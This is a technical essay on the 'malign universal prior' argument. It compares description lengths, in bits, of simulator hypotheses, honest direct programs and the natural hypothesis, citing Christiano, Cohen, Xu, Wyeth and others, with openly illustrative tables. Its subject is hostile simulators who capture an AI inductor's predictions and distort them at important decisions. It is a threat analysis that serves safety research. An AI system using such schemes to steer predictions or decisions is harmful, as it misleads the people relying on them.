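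Christiano imagines a machine that reads random input. Each possible input makes a separate program, and the simulators decide to act in some programs but not in others. The inductor discards the 99% in which nobody acts. The other 1% still has ten times the weight of the natural hypothesis, so the simulators hold 91% of the combined weight while using a hundredth of the resources they would need to act in every program. Cohen's rule about coin flips doesn't cover this case, because the inductor's prediction depends on all of the outcomes together.

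The calculation also assumes that the natural hypothesis is the only competitor. If other simulators want a different false prediction, any weight one group gives up helps the others. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a hundred universes with equal weight and conflicting aims, and suggests that each could act with 1% probability. Each then loses nearly 7 bits, and together they have as much weight as one such universe that always acts.

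### Sending the data and distorting it

Cohen allows 15 bits for sending the data and another 5 for distorting it. He separates the two decisions because some civilisations might send accurate data in the belief that their existence depends on it. The 5 bits mean that only one in 32 of those who send the data would ever distort it. The inductor discards the programs of simulators who don't send the data, but the programs of those who send it and never distort it survive and support the true prediction.

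In that case, the false prediction's probability can't exceed 1/32, or about 3%, however far the simulators are ahead of the natural hypothesis. A lead of a thousand to one can offset ten bits of unwillingness to send the data, but a lead of any size can't offset unwillingness to distort it. Christiano saw no reason to separate the two decisions, since he expects most civilisations that go to this trouble to have some purpose that requires distortion.

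Timing has the same effect. If simulators distort the data at many different moments, only those who choose the present one support a false prediction now. Wyeth expects them to choose moments with short descriptions and points out that such moments must become rare. There are fewer than 2^20 (about a million) descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so in a one-day recording of 86 billion bits, at most about one moment in 82,000 can have one. An inductor who has passed many likely moments without incident should therefore worry less about an ordinary one. But Wyeth thinks the danger could last for many years, because these descriptions lengthen very slowly. Wyeth also thinks it would remain greatest around important decisions.

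### Finding the camera's data

An early critic of Christiano's argument thought the choice of data alone was enough to defeat it. The critic reasoned that simulators need all the information that specifies the camera's data in order to imitate the camera, and that their program must also contain the code for a universe with simulators. The simulator hypothesis would then always be longer than the natural one.

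This would be correct if simulators chose from every string a program might print. If the natural hypothesis takes N bits, simulators who picked strings in proportion to their weight in the universal prior would pick the camera's string with probability about 2^(−N). Specifying that string would therefore take N bits.

However, simulators have no use for most of those strings. They can simulate other universes, look for inductors whose predictions affect something they care about, and copy the data that those inductors receive. Like the rest of their planning, this search adds nothing to the program's length. They can identify the camera that feeds an inductor by studying what people on the simulated Earth are doing, so they don't need a short formula that locates it in terms of particles and fields.

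Christiano therefore estimates this part of the description length at roughly log₂ of the number of predictions that the simulators want to influence. If there are a billion such predictions and the simulators are equally likely to choose each one, they choose ours with a probability of one in a billion, which adds about 30 bits. A trillion predictions would add about 40 bits.

Cohen writes the same cost as the number of bits needed to specify the camera, minus the bits saved by considering only important predictions. To see why the two formulas agree, suppose that important strings make up a fraction 2^(−R) of the total weight of all strings. Ignoring the rest multiplies the chance of choosing any particular important string by 2^R, so the number of bits needed to specify the camera's string falls from N to N − R. If there are m important strings of equal weight, each has a fraction 2^(−R)/m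 of the total weight, so N = R + log₂(m) and N − R = log₂(m).

Christiano prefers to count predictions because Cohen's formula makes a small number the difference between two very large ones. If N is around 1,000 bits, a 3% error in either N or R changes the result by 30 bits. But Cohen's version shows something that a direct count hides. The total length of the simulator hypothesis is

own physics + own bridge rule + willingness + (N − R).

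The natural hypothesis takes N bits, so N cancels in the comparison. The simulator hypothesis is shorter exactly when the simulators' physics, bridge rule and willingness to act together take fewer than R bits.

The true physics is part of N, so simulators who consider all universes have to pick ours out of them. The simulator hypothesis therefore doesn't save the full difference in length between the simulators' short laws and our long ones, because the length of our laws is counted as part of the target. Short laws still help by keeping the first three terms below R.

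### How much importance saves

In Christiano's example, one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which makes R about 50 bits. Simulators who need, say, 40 bits for their physics, 30 for their bridge rule and 10 for willingness would still be 30 bits behind. But R could be much larger, since one in a quadrillion is a modest estimate of how rare important data is among everything a program could read. Christiano suggests that a camera that guides a robot's decisions may gain about 50 bits just from being more important than other places on Earth.

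The critic replied that a string can't be both important and complicated, arguing that processes that take many bits to specify occur rarely, so predicting them is seldom useful. Christiano answered that the robot's camera is no simpler to describe than any other place on the planet. If he is right, people's reasons for caring about a camera make simulators more likely to choose it but don't shorten the natural program that reads it.

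Xu guesses that one in a thousand decisions based on the universal prior is important enough to attract simulators, which saves 10 bits. He calls this guess conservative. His figure is smaller than Christiano's because he starts from a narrower set, which already excludes dust clouds, empty planets and cameras that have nothing to do with an inductor. Those exclusions account for most of the saving in Christiano's example.

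In Wyeth's version, simulators ignore planets without decision-makers, so the rarer decision-makers are, the shorter the pointer simulators need. By Hutter's figures, picking out the Earth takes about 78 bits. If one planet in a trillion has decision-makers, ignoring the others saves 40 of those bits and leaves 38. If the Earth is the only one, simulators need none of the 78 bits.

Wyeth allows that an inhabited planet may already have a shorter description than an arbitrary one, which would shorten the natural hypothesis too. But the natural program must still specify that its data comes from a sensor on a robot or attached to a brain, rather than from a nearby rock.

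The saving R also can't be larger than the length of the shortest program that selects important predictions without any simulators, because such a program would itself give those strings weight.

### Choosing fewer targets

Cohen points out that simulators don't, on average, reduce the bits needed to specify the target by choosing fewer targets. A civilisation that cares about a single inductor has only one prediction to influence, so it needs log₂(1) = 0 bits to specify it, but that prediction is less likely to be ours. Suppose each civilisation covers only 1% of the important predictions, which saves it about 7 bits on each of them. If different civilisations choose different targets, about 1% of them choose ours, and multiplying their weight by 1% adds the 7 bits back.

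The number in Christiano's formula has to count every prediction that simulators of this kind might choose, not just those on one civilisation's list. Narrowing the list only helps simulators target our predictions if most civilisations would include them.

Simulators also have a reason to cover many targets. In Christiano's original argument, they match the mixture of data that important inductors receive, giving a larger share to the data of more important inductors. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, no other predictions do better on average over that mixture. The simulators' relative weight therefore tends to rise as data arrives, though it may fall for an inductor they consider unimportant.

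Christiano infers that the simulators would probably control either nearly every important prediction or very few. If their channel has more weight than all the ordinary ways of specifying an important prediction, they can cover the whole mixture and control nearly every such prediction. If it has much less, they might take over a few predictions by concentrating on them, but an inductor chosen at random would be at little risk.

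### Inductors who use the right language

Simulators can also ignore inductors whose language gives the simulators' universe a long description, because the simulators would have hardly any weight with those inductors. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, which saves the simulators 20 to 30 bits. In Christiano's story, about one civilisation in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines, so simulators whose physics fits a small Turing machine save 20 bits. The saving would be smaller if their universe had a short description in many languages, or if most civilisations settled on the same few. It can be added to the saving for importance only if the two are independent. If the civilisations that make the most important decisions tend to use similar languages, adding the savings counts some of the excluded inductors twice.

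In 2020 the blogger interstice, who calls this saving the "lexical update", doubted that it would exceed the bits the simulators need to find our world. If the simulators' universe has a short description in the inductor's language, V, and ours has one in another language, U, the simulators might naturally care most about universes that are short in V, like their own. It seemed to interstice that they would need some bits to start caring about universes that are short in U, and more bits to find ours among them.

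Christiano replied that the simulators can keep weighing universes by their length in V. Our universe may be long in that language, but the natural hypothesis is also a V program and has to describe the same universe, so this adds the same length to both the simulator and natural hypotheses. The next table illustrates his comparison with made-up numbers, except for the 20 bits for language.

| What the program or the simulators must pick out | Natural hypothesis | Simulators' choice of target |
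|---|---|---|
| Our universe, described in V | 600 | 600 |
| Data that someone uses for important predictions | 370 | 0 |
| An inductor whose language is V | 20 | 0 |
| Our camera among the inputs of such inductors | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,020 | 630 |

Here R, the difference between the totals, is 390 bits. Only 20 of those bits come from the language. The simulators win if their own physics, bridge rule and willingness together take fewer than 390 bits. They could save another ten bits by skipping universes that have no suitable inductor, if one universe in a thousand, by weight, has one.

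This persuaded interstice, who then restated the argument as it applies to a program that selects important predictions directly. Such a program must describe U, to specify which universes matter, and V, to specify which inductors to look for. In interstice's count, the description length for simulators also includes U, because only some of them will care about universes that have short descriptions in U. But it doesn't include V, because simulators find V by studying their own physics and asking which languages describe it briefly. Christiano thinks this makes the description substantially shorter, since a language's description of itself is usually much longer than the simplest universes one can write in it.

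The simulators may need fewer bits for U than interstice allowed. Suppose our universe takes 400 bits in U, and an interpreter for U takes 100 bits in V. The natural program can include the interpreter, so it describes our universe in 500 bits. Simulators who judge universes by their length in U need only 400 bits to pick ours, plus enough bits to account for the improbability that they judge universes this way. If one civilisation in a thousand does so, that adds ten bits, and this part of their description is 90 bits shorter than the natural program. Christiano expects advanced civilisations to weigh universes by something better considered than an arbitrary programming language, which would make them more likely to use U. If U is one of many languages that civilisations might adopt, the chance could be as low as one in 2^100, which would remove the 90-bit advantage.

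## Rival short programs and the published totals

Simulators also have to compete with programs that look for important data and output it without distorting it. In his reply to Christiano, Cohen describes one that contains no simulators. It picks a possible universe at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior, and checks whether anyone there uses the universal prior to make an important decision. If so, it prints the data that this person's inductor receives. If not, it tries another universe. Simulators choose their targets in much the same way but have a motive to distort the data. This program prints the data unchanged, so an inductor that relied on it would get accurate predictions.

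Christiano argued that any competitor must also concentrate on important predictions, and that simulators do this without any extra code. Cohen answered that Christiano needed only a few sentences to describe the restriction, so a program could contain it. In his view, what the inductor should predict depends on whether "the data that important decision-makers use" or "what civilisations sometimes write" is the shorter description. If the first is shorter, the inductor can expect the data to continue normally, but if the second is, it should usually expect a distortion.

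Cohen admits he doesn't know how to write the restriction as code, but he presumes a fairly short way exists because the concept is fairly simple. A cubic metre of iron on the Moon is also a simple concept, yet Xu expects it to take a great deal of code. The direct program needs a test for important decisions that works in universes with all sorts of physics, and a way to run all those universes. Christiano's reply is about the second requirement.

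### A language described in itself

To give each universe the same weight as the inductor does, the direct program must contain a self-interpreter, which is a description of the inductor's language written in that same language. Christiano thinks that in a simple language, even a simple self-interpreter is far longer than descriptions of the simplest universes.

John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004 to give description length a simple and concrete definition, according to his *Binary Lambda Calculus*. The language writes the lambda calculus directly in bits. Its self-interpreter takes 232 bits (29 bytes), according to Tromp's notes on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. A shorter one may exist, so 232 bits is only an upper limit on the minimum length. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) uses compact interpreters of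 this kind to derive explicit upper limits on the lengths of programs.

The figure of 232 bits is much larger than the 33 to 56 bits that pick out one of the small Turing machines in the busy beaver surveys. Some universal Turing machines take fewer than 232 bits. One with six states and four symbols takes about 135 bits by the same formula. But such machines need very long input, so a universe that takes 600 bits in the inductor's language might take many thousands on one of them. The direct program would save 97 bits on the interpreter but add far more to the description of our universe.

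These comparisons support Christiano's claim but don't prove it, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program in Tromp's language that runs a universe with life. If 100 bits were enough, the self-interpreter would be more than twice as long as that program.

The reply fails for some other languages. Python's exec serves as a self-interpreter and is only a few characters long. In such a language, the direct program needs hardly any code to run other universes, and its length depends almost entirely on the test for important decisions. Machine code is at the other extreme. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (justine, 2022) presents an interpreter for Tromp's language that runs on ordinary PC processors. Its 383 bytes are 3,064 bits, about 13 times the length of Tromp's self-interpreter.

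Cohen also thinks that simulators face the same overhead. An advanced civilisation can only live in a universe whose laws allow general computation, and he expects simple computations to arise by themselves in at least as many universes as life does. The direct program might then be a simple universe in which the search for important data happens by chance. But evolution favours whatever survives, and nothing comparable favours this search. If the search takes 300 bits to specify and arises only by accident, the bridge rule must specify the rare place where it arose. Simulators, by contrast, write the search program because they want its results. Cohen accepts that intuitions can reasonably differ here.

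### Cohen's table

Cohen later put numbers on the disagreement. He gave ranges that he thought had a 50% chance of containing his own estimates after an hour's work, so they aren't limits on the true values.

| What has to happen | Range in bits | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program hasn't printed anything by then | 10–30 | 18 |
| They make a good guess about a channel they can control | 18–150 | 40 |
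| They decide to send the data of important inductors | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to distort it later | 1–12 | 5 |
| Simulators in total | 47–277 | 96 |
| Direct program | 18–100 | 30 |

The totals for the simulators are sums of the five rows. Adding the low ends of the ranges together, and likewise the high ends, normally exaggerates the uncertainty, but Cohen thinks his errors mostly go in the same direction. He also leaves out the bits a program needs to do anything more interesting than print zeros forever. Including them would add the same unknown number to both totals, so leaving them out doesn't affect the comparison.

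By the point estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter than the simulators, so it outweighs them by about 7 × 10^19 to one. Nearly all inductors would then be safe from distortion.

The estimate for the direct program is hard to defend in a simple language, because it allows only 30 bits for both the self-interpreter and the test for important decisions, and Tromp's self-interpreter alone takes 232. If we replace the 30 with 232 and change nothing else, the simulators are ahead by 136 bits. In a language with something like exec, 30 bits is less implausible, although the test would have to be extraordinarily short. Cohen's 18 bits for a late start may be a little high, since a round starting time takes about ten.

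The table doesn't show whether either program is shorter than the natural hypothesis. Cohen leaves out the bits for choosing our camera from all the important data, because the simulators and the direct program both need them. To include the natural hypothesis, we can use R, the number of bits saved by ignoring unimportant data, counting only the data that natural programs print. The natural hypothesis takes N bits. Each of the others takes N − R bits for the target plus its own bits from the table, so we can compare R with 96 for the simulator hypothesis and 30 for the direct program. If one part in a quadrillion of the natural programs' weight goes to important data, R is 50, and the natural hypothesis is 46 bits shorter than the simulator hypothesis and 20 bits longer than the direct program. If R is 390, as in the earlier made-up example, the natural hypothesis is longer than both.

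### A program that looks for signals

Christiano objected that Cohen's table gives the direct program an unfair advantage. The direct program searches through many universes, while the simulators have to arise in one particular universe and guess which part of it a program reads. He suggested comparing the direct program with one that also searches many universes, but looks for signals that a civilisation makes on purpose. The length of this program would replace the first three rows of the table, which add up to 76 bits. This change would also remove most of the 15 bits for deciding to send the data, because the search skips civilisations that send nothing.

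Both programs then have the same structure and differ only in what they look for. Christiano thinks it very likely that recognising the easiest signal takes less code than recognising an important decision. Simulators can adapt their signal to the search, but nobody designs an inductor so that a short program can recognise it.

Cohen agreed that searching for signals would save a significant number of bits compared with his first three rows. Thinking about it also led him to lower his estimate for guessing a channel from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, which reduces the simulators' original total to 81 bits.

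He still saw no large difference between the two searches. Worlds with important decisions are probably the ones that contain civilisations, and a search for signals must also combine several signals or choose between them, then turn their physical form into bits. He also warned against assuming that a narrower category takes more code to define, since it's probably easier to search for primes than for numbers with fewer than six factors. His first guess was that the two searches would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

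That is close enough that either total could be the smaller one. If the search for signals takes 15 bits instead of 30 and removes all the bits for deciding to send the data, the distortion adds only another 5. The simulators' total is then 20 bits, 10 fewer than the direct program's. If the search takes 45 bits and doesn't reduce the other terms, their total is 65 bits, 35 more than the direct program's.

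The search for signals may also have the advantage that it doesn't have to cover every universe in the prior, because the signals can come from any civilisation. A program that runs one cellular automaton from many starting patterns might be enough, and that needs no self-interpreter. The direct program has to include our universe in its search and give it a reasonable share of the weight.

### Sixteen bytes and a megabyte

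*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* has a much simpler total. Xu allows six bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, eight for a starting pattern and two for reading a cell at intervals, or 16 bytes (128 bits) in all. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits), and the width of that range is many times larger than any lead in Cohen's table.

Xu compares this total with the amount of data that an inductor will have seen before an important decision. The data has to show that someone is using the universal prior, that the decision is important, and which universal machine the inductor uses. He estimates the data at a million bytes or more and concludes that every surviving program must be at least that long. Specifying a universe with simulators would take at most a thousand of those bytes, leaving nearly a million to specify features that make its inhabitants want to influence this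 particular decision. He concedes that this reasoning may be backwards.

The megabyte of data doesn't favor the simulator hypotheses, because the shortest program that prints the data can be much shorter than the data itself. For example, a very short program prints the first eight million binary digits of √2, which fill a megabyte. The natural hypothesis may likewise account for most of a megabyte of camera data with a few thousand bits that specify the physics and a bridge rule. The rest is noise, which adds the same length to both hypotheses and so cancels when they are compared.

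Using any of the remaining bytes lowers a program's weight, because every extra byte divides it by 256, whether the program is 20 bytes long or a million. If the simulator hypothesis needs 100 more bytes to make the simulators interested in our decision, its weight falls by a factor of 256^100 relative to the natural hypothesis, unless the natural hypothesis needs those bytes too.

Xu's figures can also favor the natural hypothesis. If R were only the 30 to 40 bits he allows for language and importance, a 128-bit universe would lose to the natural hypothesis by about 90 bits or more. R is probably much larger, because those two savings leave out what simulators gain by ignoring places without inductors. The outcome depends on that omitted saving, not on the megabyte.

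A reviewer of the post made a similar complaint and asked for at least an attempt at numerical estimates. The reviewer thought the central question was how many universes full of simulators, and how many people using the universal prior, fit into programs below a certain length.

### The same laws in both universes

In Wei Dai's version, the two hypotheses share the same laws, so these cancel and only the starting states and pointers need comparing. The simulators build full-scale physical replicas, so the directions from the planet to the camera, and from the camera's states to bits, are also the same and cancel. A full comparison also has to include the improbability that a civilisation builds replicas at all.

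Dai's trillion replicas of our world shorten the pointer by 40 bits, but only if the simulators have already chosen our world. If a civilisation instead divides a trillion replicas equally among a billion important worlds, ours gets a thousand, which shorten the pointer by ten bits. If there are a quadrillion important worlds, only one civilisation in a thousand builds a replica of ours, which adds ten bits to the description length of the simulator hypothesis.

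A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* asks whether simulators in our own future could reuse the records of what the inductor saw. The starting states would then cancel as well, and the simulators wouldn't need to calculate the data. But the decision would already be in their past, so it's hard to see why they would want to distort it.

In his post, Wyeth argues that a pointer to our inductor can't be much longer than the physics of the simulators' universe, because a universe full of intelligent life contains a definition of intelligence. An honest program could run the simulators' universe, use its inhabitants as examples, and then look for something similar in ours.

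Wyeth also lists two conditions on our side. Our universe must be computable, preferably by a short program, because if the program is long, the simulators have to run far more simulations to include it. The inductor must also be able to reason about the simulators, which is difficult if it can only approximate them. Even if every condition holds, Wyeth doesn't think the simulators start far ahead of their competitors, and he expects their weight to fall over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

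He doesn't put any of this in bits. If each of his eight conditions held in one case in ten, independently of the others, they would add about 27 bits, though some of these are already counted under the physics and the willingness to act. Wyeth's post is the newest of the ten ranked most relevant in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject last edited in February 2026. Cohen's table from 2021 still seems to be the most detailed published count.

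### One count for three programs

The next table compares totals for all three competitors. The figures in the natural column and for the choice of target come from the earlier made-up example. The figure for the simulators' physics comes from Xu's Game of Life with its starting pattern, the one for their willingness is Cohen's estimate, and the one for the self-interpreter is Tromp's. The other figures are invented. Because the figures come from different languages, the totals only illustrate how the entries affect one another.

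| Bits needed for | Natural hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Direct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the universe it starts with | 600 | 112 | 0 |
| Self-interpreter | 0 | 0 | 232 |
| Finding and reading the data | 370 | 60 | 300 |
| Willingness to send and distort | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Choosing our universe | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Choosing an inductor with the right language | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing our camera | 30 | 30 | 30 |
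| Total | 1,020 | 822 | 1,162 |

The simulator hypothesis is 198 bits shorter than the natural hypothesis and 340 bits shorter than the direct program. But if a 300-bit test for important data exists, the natural hypothesis can use it too. It runs our physics, applies the test and picks our camera from the results, which reduces its total to 950 bits. It doesn't need a self-interpreter, because it runs only one universe. The direct program's one advantage is that it already contains the inductor's language, so it saves 20 bits by skipping inductors who use a different one.

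This makes the dispute over self-interpreters less important. Even if Christiano is right about their length, an honest program can avoid the added length by starting with our physics. The length of the test matters more. In the next table, the natural hypothesis uses either the test or its ordinary 370-bit rule, whichever is shorter. The last column assumes a language in which a self-interpreter takes eight bits.

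| Length of the test | Natural hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Direct program | Direct program, built-in interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 750 | 822 | 962 | 738 |
| 150 | 800 | 822 | 1,012 | 788 |
| 200 | 850 | 822 | 1,062 | 838 |
| 300 | 950 | 822 | 1,162 | 938 |
| 400 | 1,020 | 822 | 1,262 | 1,038 |

With these numbers, honest programs outweigh simulators only if the test takes less than about 180 bits. Nobody has written such a test, so nobody knows whether it would be that short.

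Wyeth's borrowed definition of intelligence gives a way to think about the test's length. The test could contain the simulators' 112 bits of physics, plus extra code to recognise beings like them, and the data they use, in a universe with different laws. The natural hypothesis would then take 762 bits plus the extra code, and would be shorter than the simulator hypothesis if that code took fewer than 60 bits. Making the simulators' physics longer wouldn't change this threshold, since both programs contain it. In the simulator hypothesis, a channel and a willingness to act take the place of the extra code. Sixty bits seems very little for recognising a decision-maker across different laws of physics, which favours Christiano, but the 60 bits assigned to the simulators' channel are also a guess.

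The size of the smallest universe with life matters less. If no tiny universe supports life, simulators can live under our laws and concentrate on worlds that share them. Specifying their physics then takes 600 bits, but they no longer need 600 bits to choose our universe. If their bridge rule takes 200 bits because it has to handle physics like ours, their total is 850 bits, only 28 more than before.

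The length of the channel's rule matters more than the simulators' willingness to act. The natural hypothesis needs 420 bits in all to find and read our camera. If the simulators' channel also took 420 bits, their best total would be 1,070 bits, and the natural hypothesis would lead by 50 bits without any test. Willingness changes the result only when the totals are close. With a 200-bit test, the simulators lead by 28 bits, but they would lose that lead if they were 270 million times less willing to act than Cohen estimates.

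### Charging for running time

All these totals ignore running time. A speed prior also penalises slow programs, and the version Xu describes adds the logarithm of each program's running time to its length. If the logarithm is base 2, taking a thousand times as many steps adds about ten bits.

Seth Lloyd has estimated that the visible universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. If the natural hypothesis takes that many steps, its penalty is 399 bits. Suppose the simulators run an exact copy of our universe, each step of the copy takes a billion steps of theirs, and the copy accounts for a billionth of everything that happens in their universe. Their program then takes 10^138 steps and its penalty is 458 bits, about 60 more than the natural hypothesis. This reduces the simulators' lead from 198 bits to 138. With a 200-bit test, they go from 28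 bits ahead to 32 behind.

Simulators could also finish sooner than the natural hypothesis. They might calculate only the Earth in detail and approximate the rest. If this reduced their total to 10^100 steps, their runtime penalty would be 66 bits lower than that of the natural hypothesis, and their lead would grow. A program that starts with our physics can use the same shortcuts, but it has to contain them as code, whereas the simulators discover them while the program runs.

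The runtime penalty also removes two of the simulators' advantages. Rare life, which otherwise adds almost no bits, can add up to 166 if the chance of life per planet is one in 10^50 and the program has to run that many more planets. Late starting times also add bits, however briefly the number can be described. Starting at tick 2^100 adds at least 100 bits, and starting at a busy beaver number as large as Xu suggests would add more bits than anyone could write down.

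Faster programs also become stronger competitors. A program that predicts the camera in 10^20 steps without simulating a universe gets a penalty of only 66 bits. It can be 333 bits longer than the natural hypothesis and still have the same weight if it predicts equally well. A general learning method might be short enough, but it would lose bits to its mistakes while learning.

The natural hypothesis could take far more than 10^120 steps, because an exact simulation of quantum physics on an ordinary computer may take exponentially longer. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter proposes replacing a gradual penalty with a firm limit on both length and running time. Another replies that such limits would usually exclude our own universe, since running it takes so much computation. The inductor would then have to rely on faster approximations, and the commenters disagree about whether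 such an approximation could have its own goals and choose when to make a false prediction.
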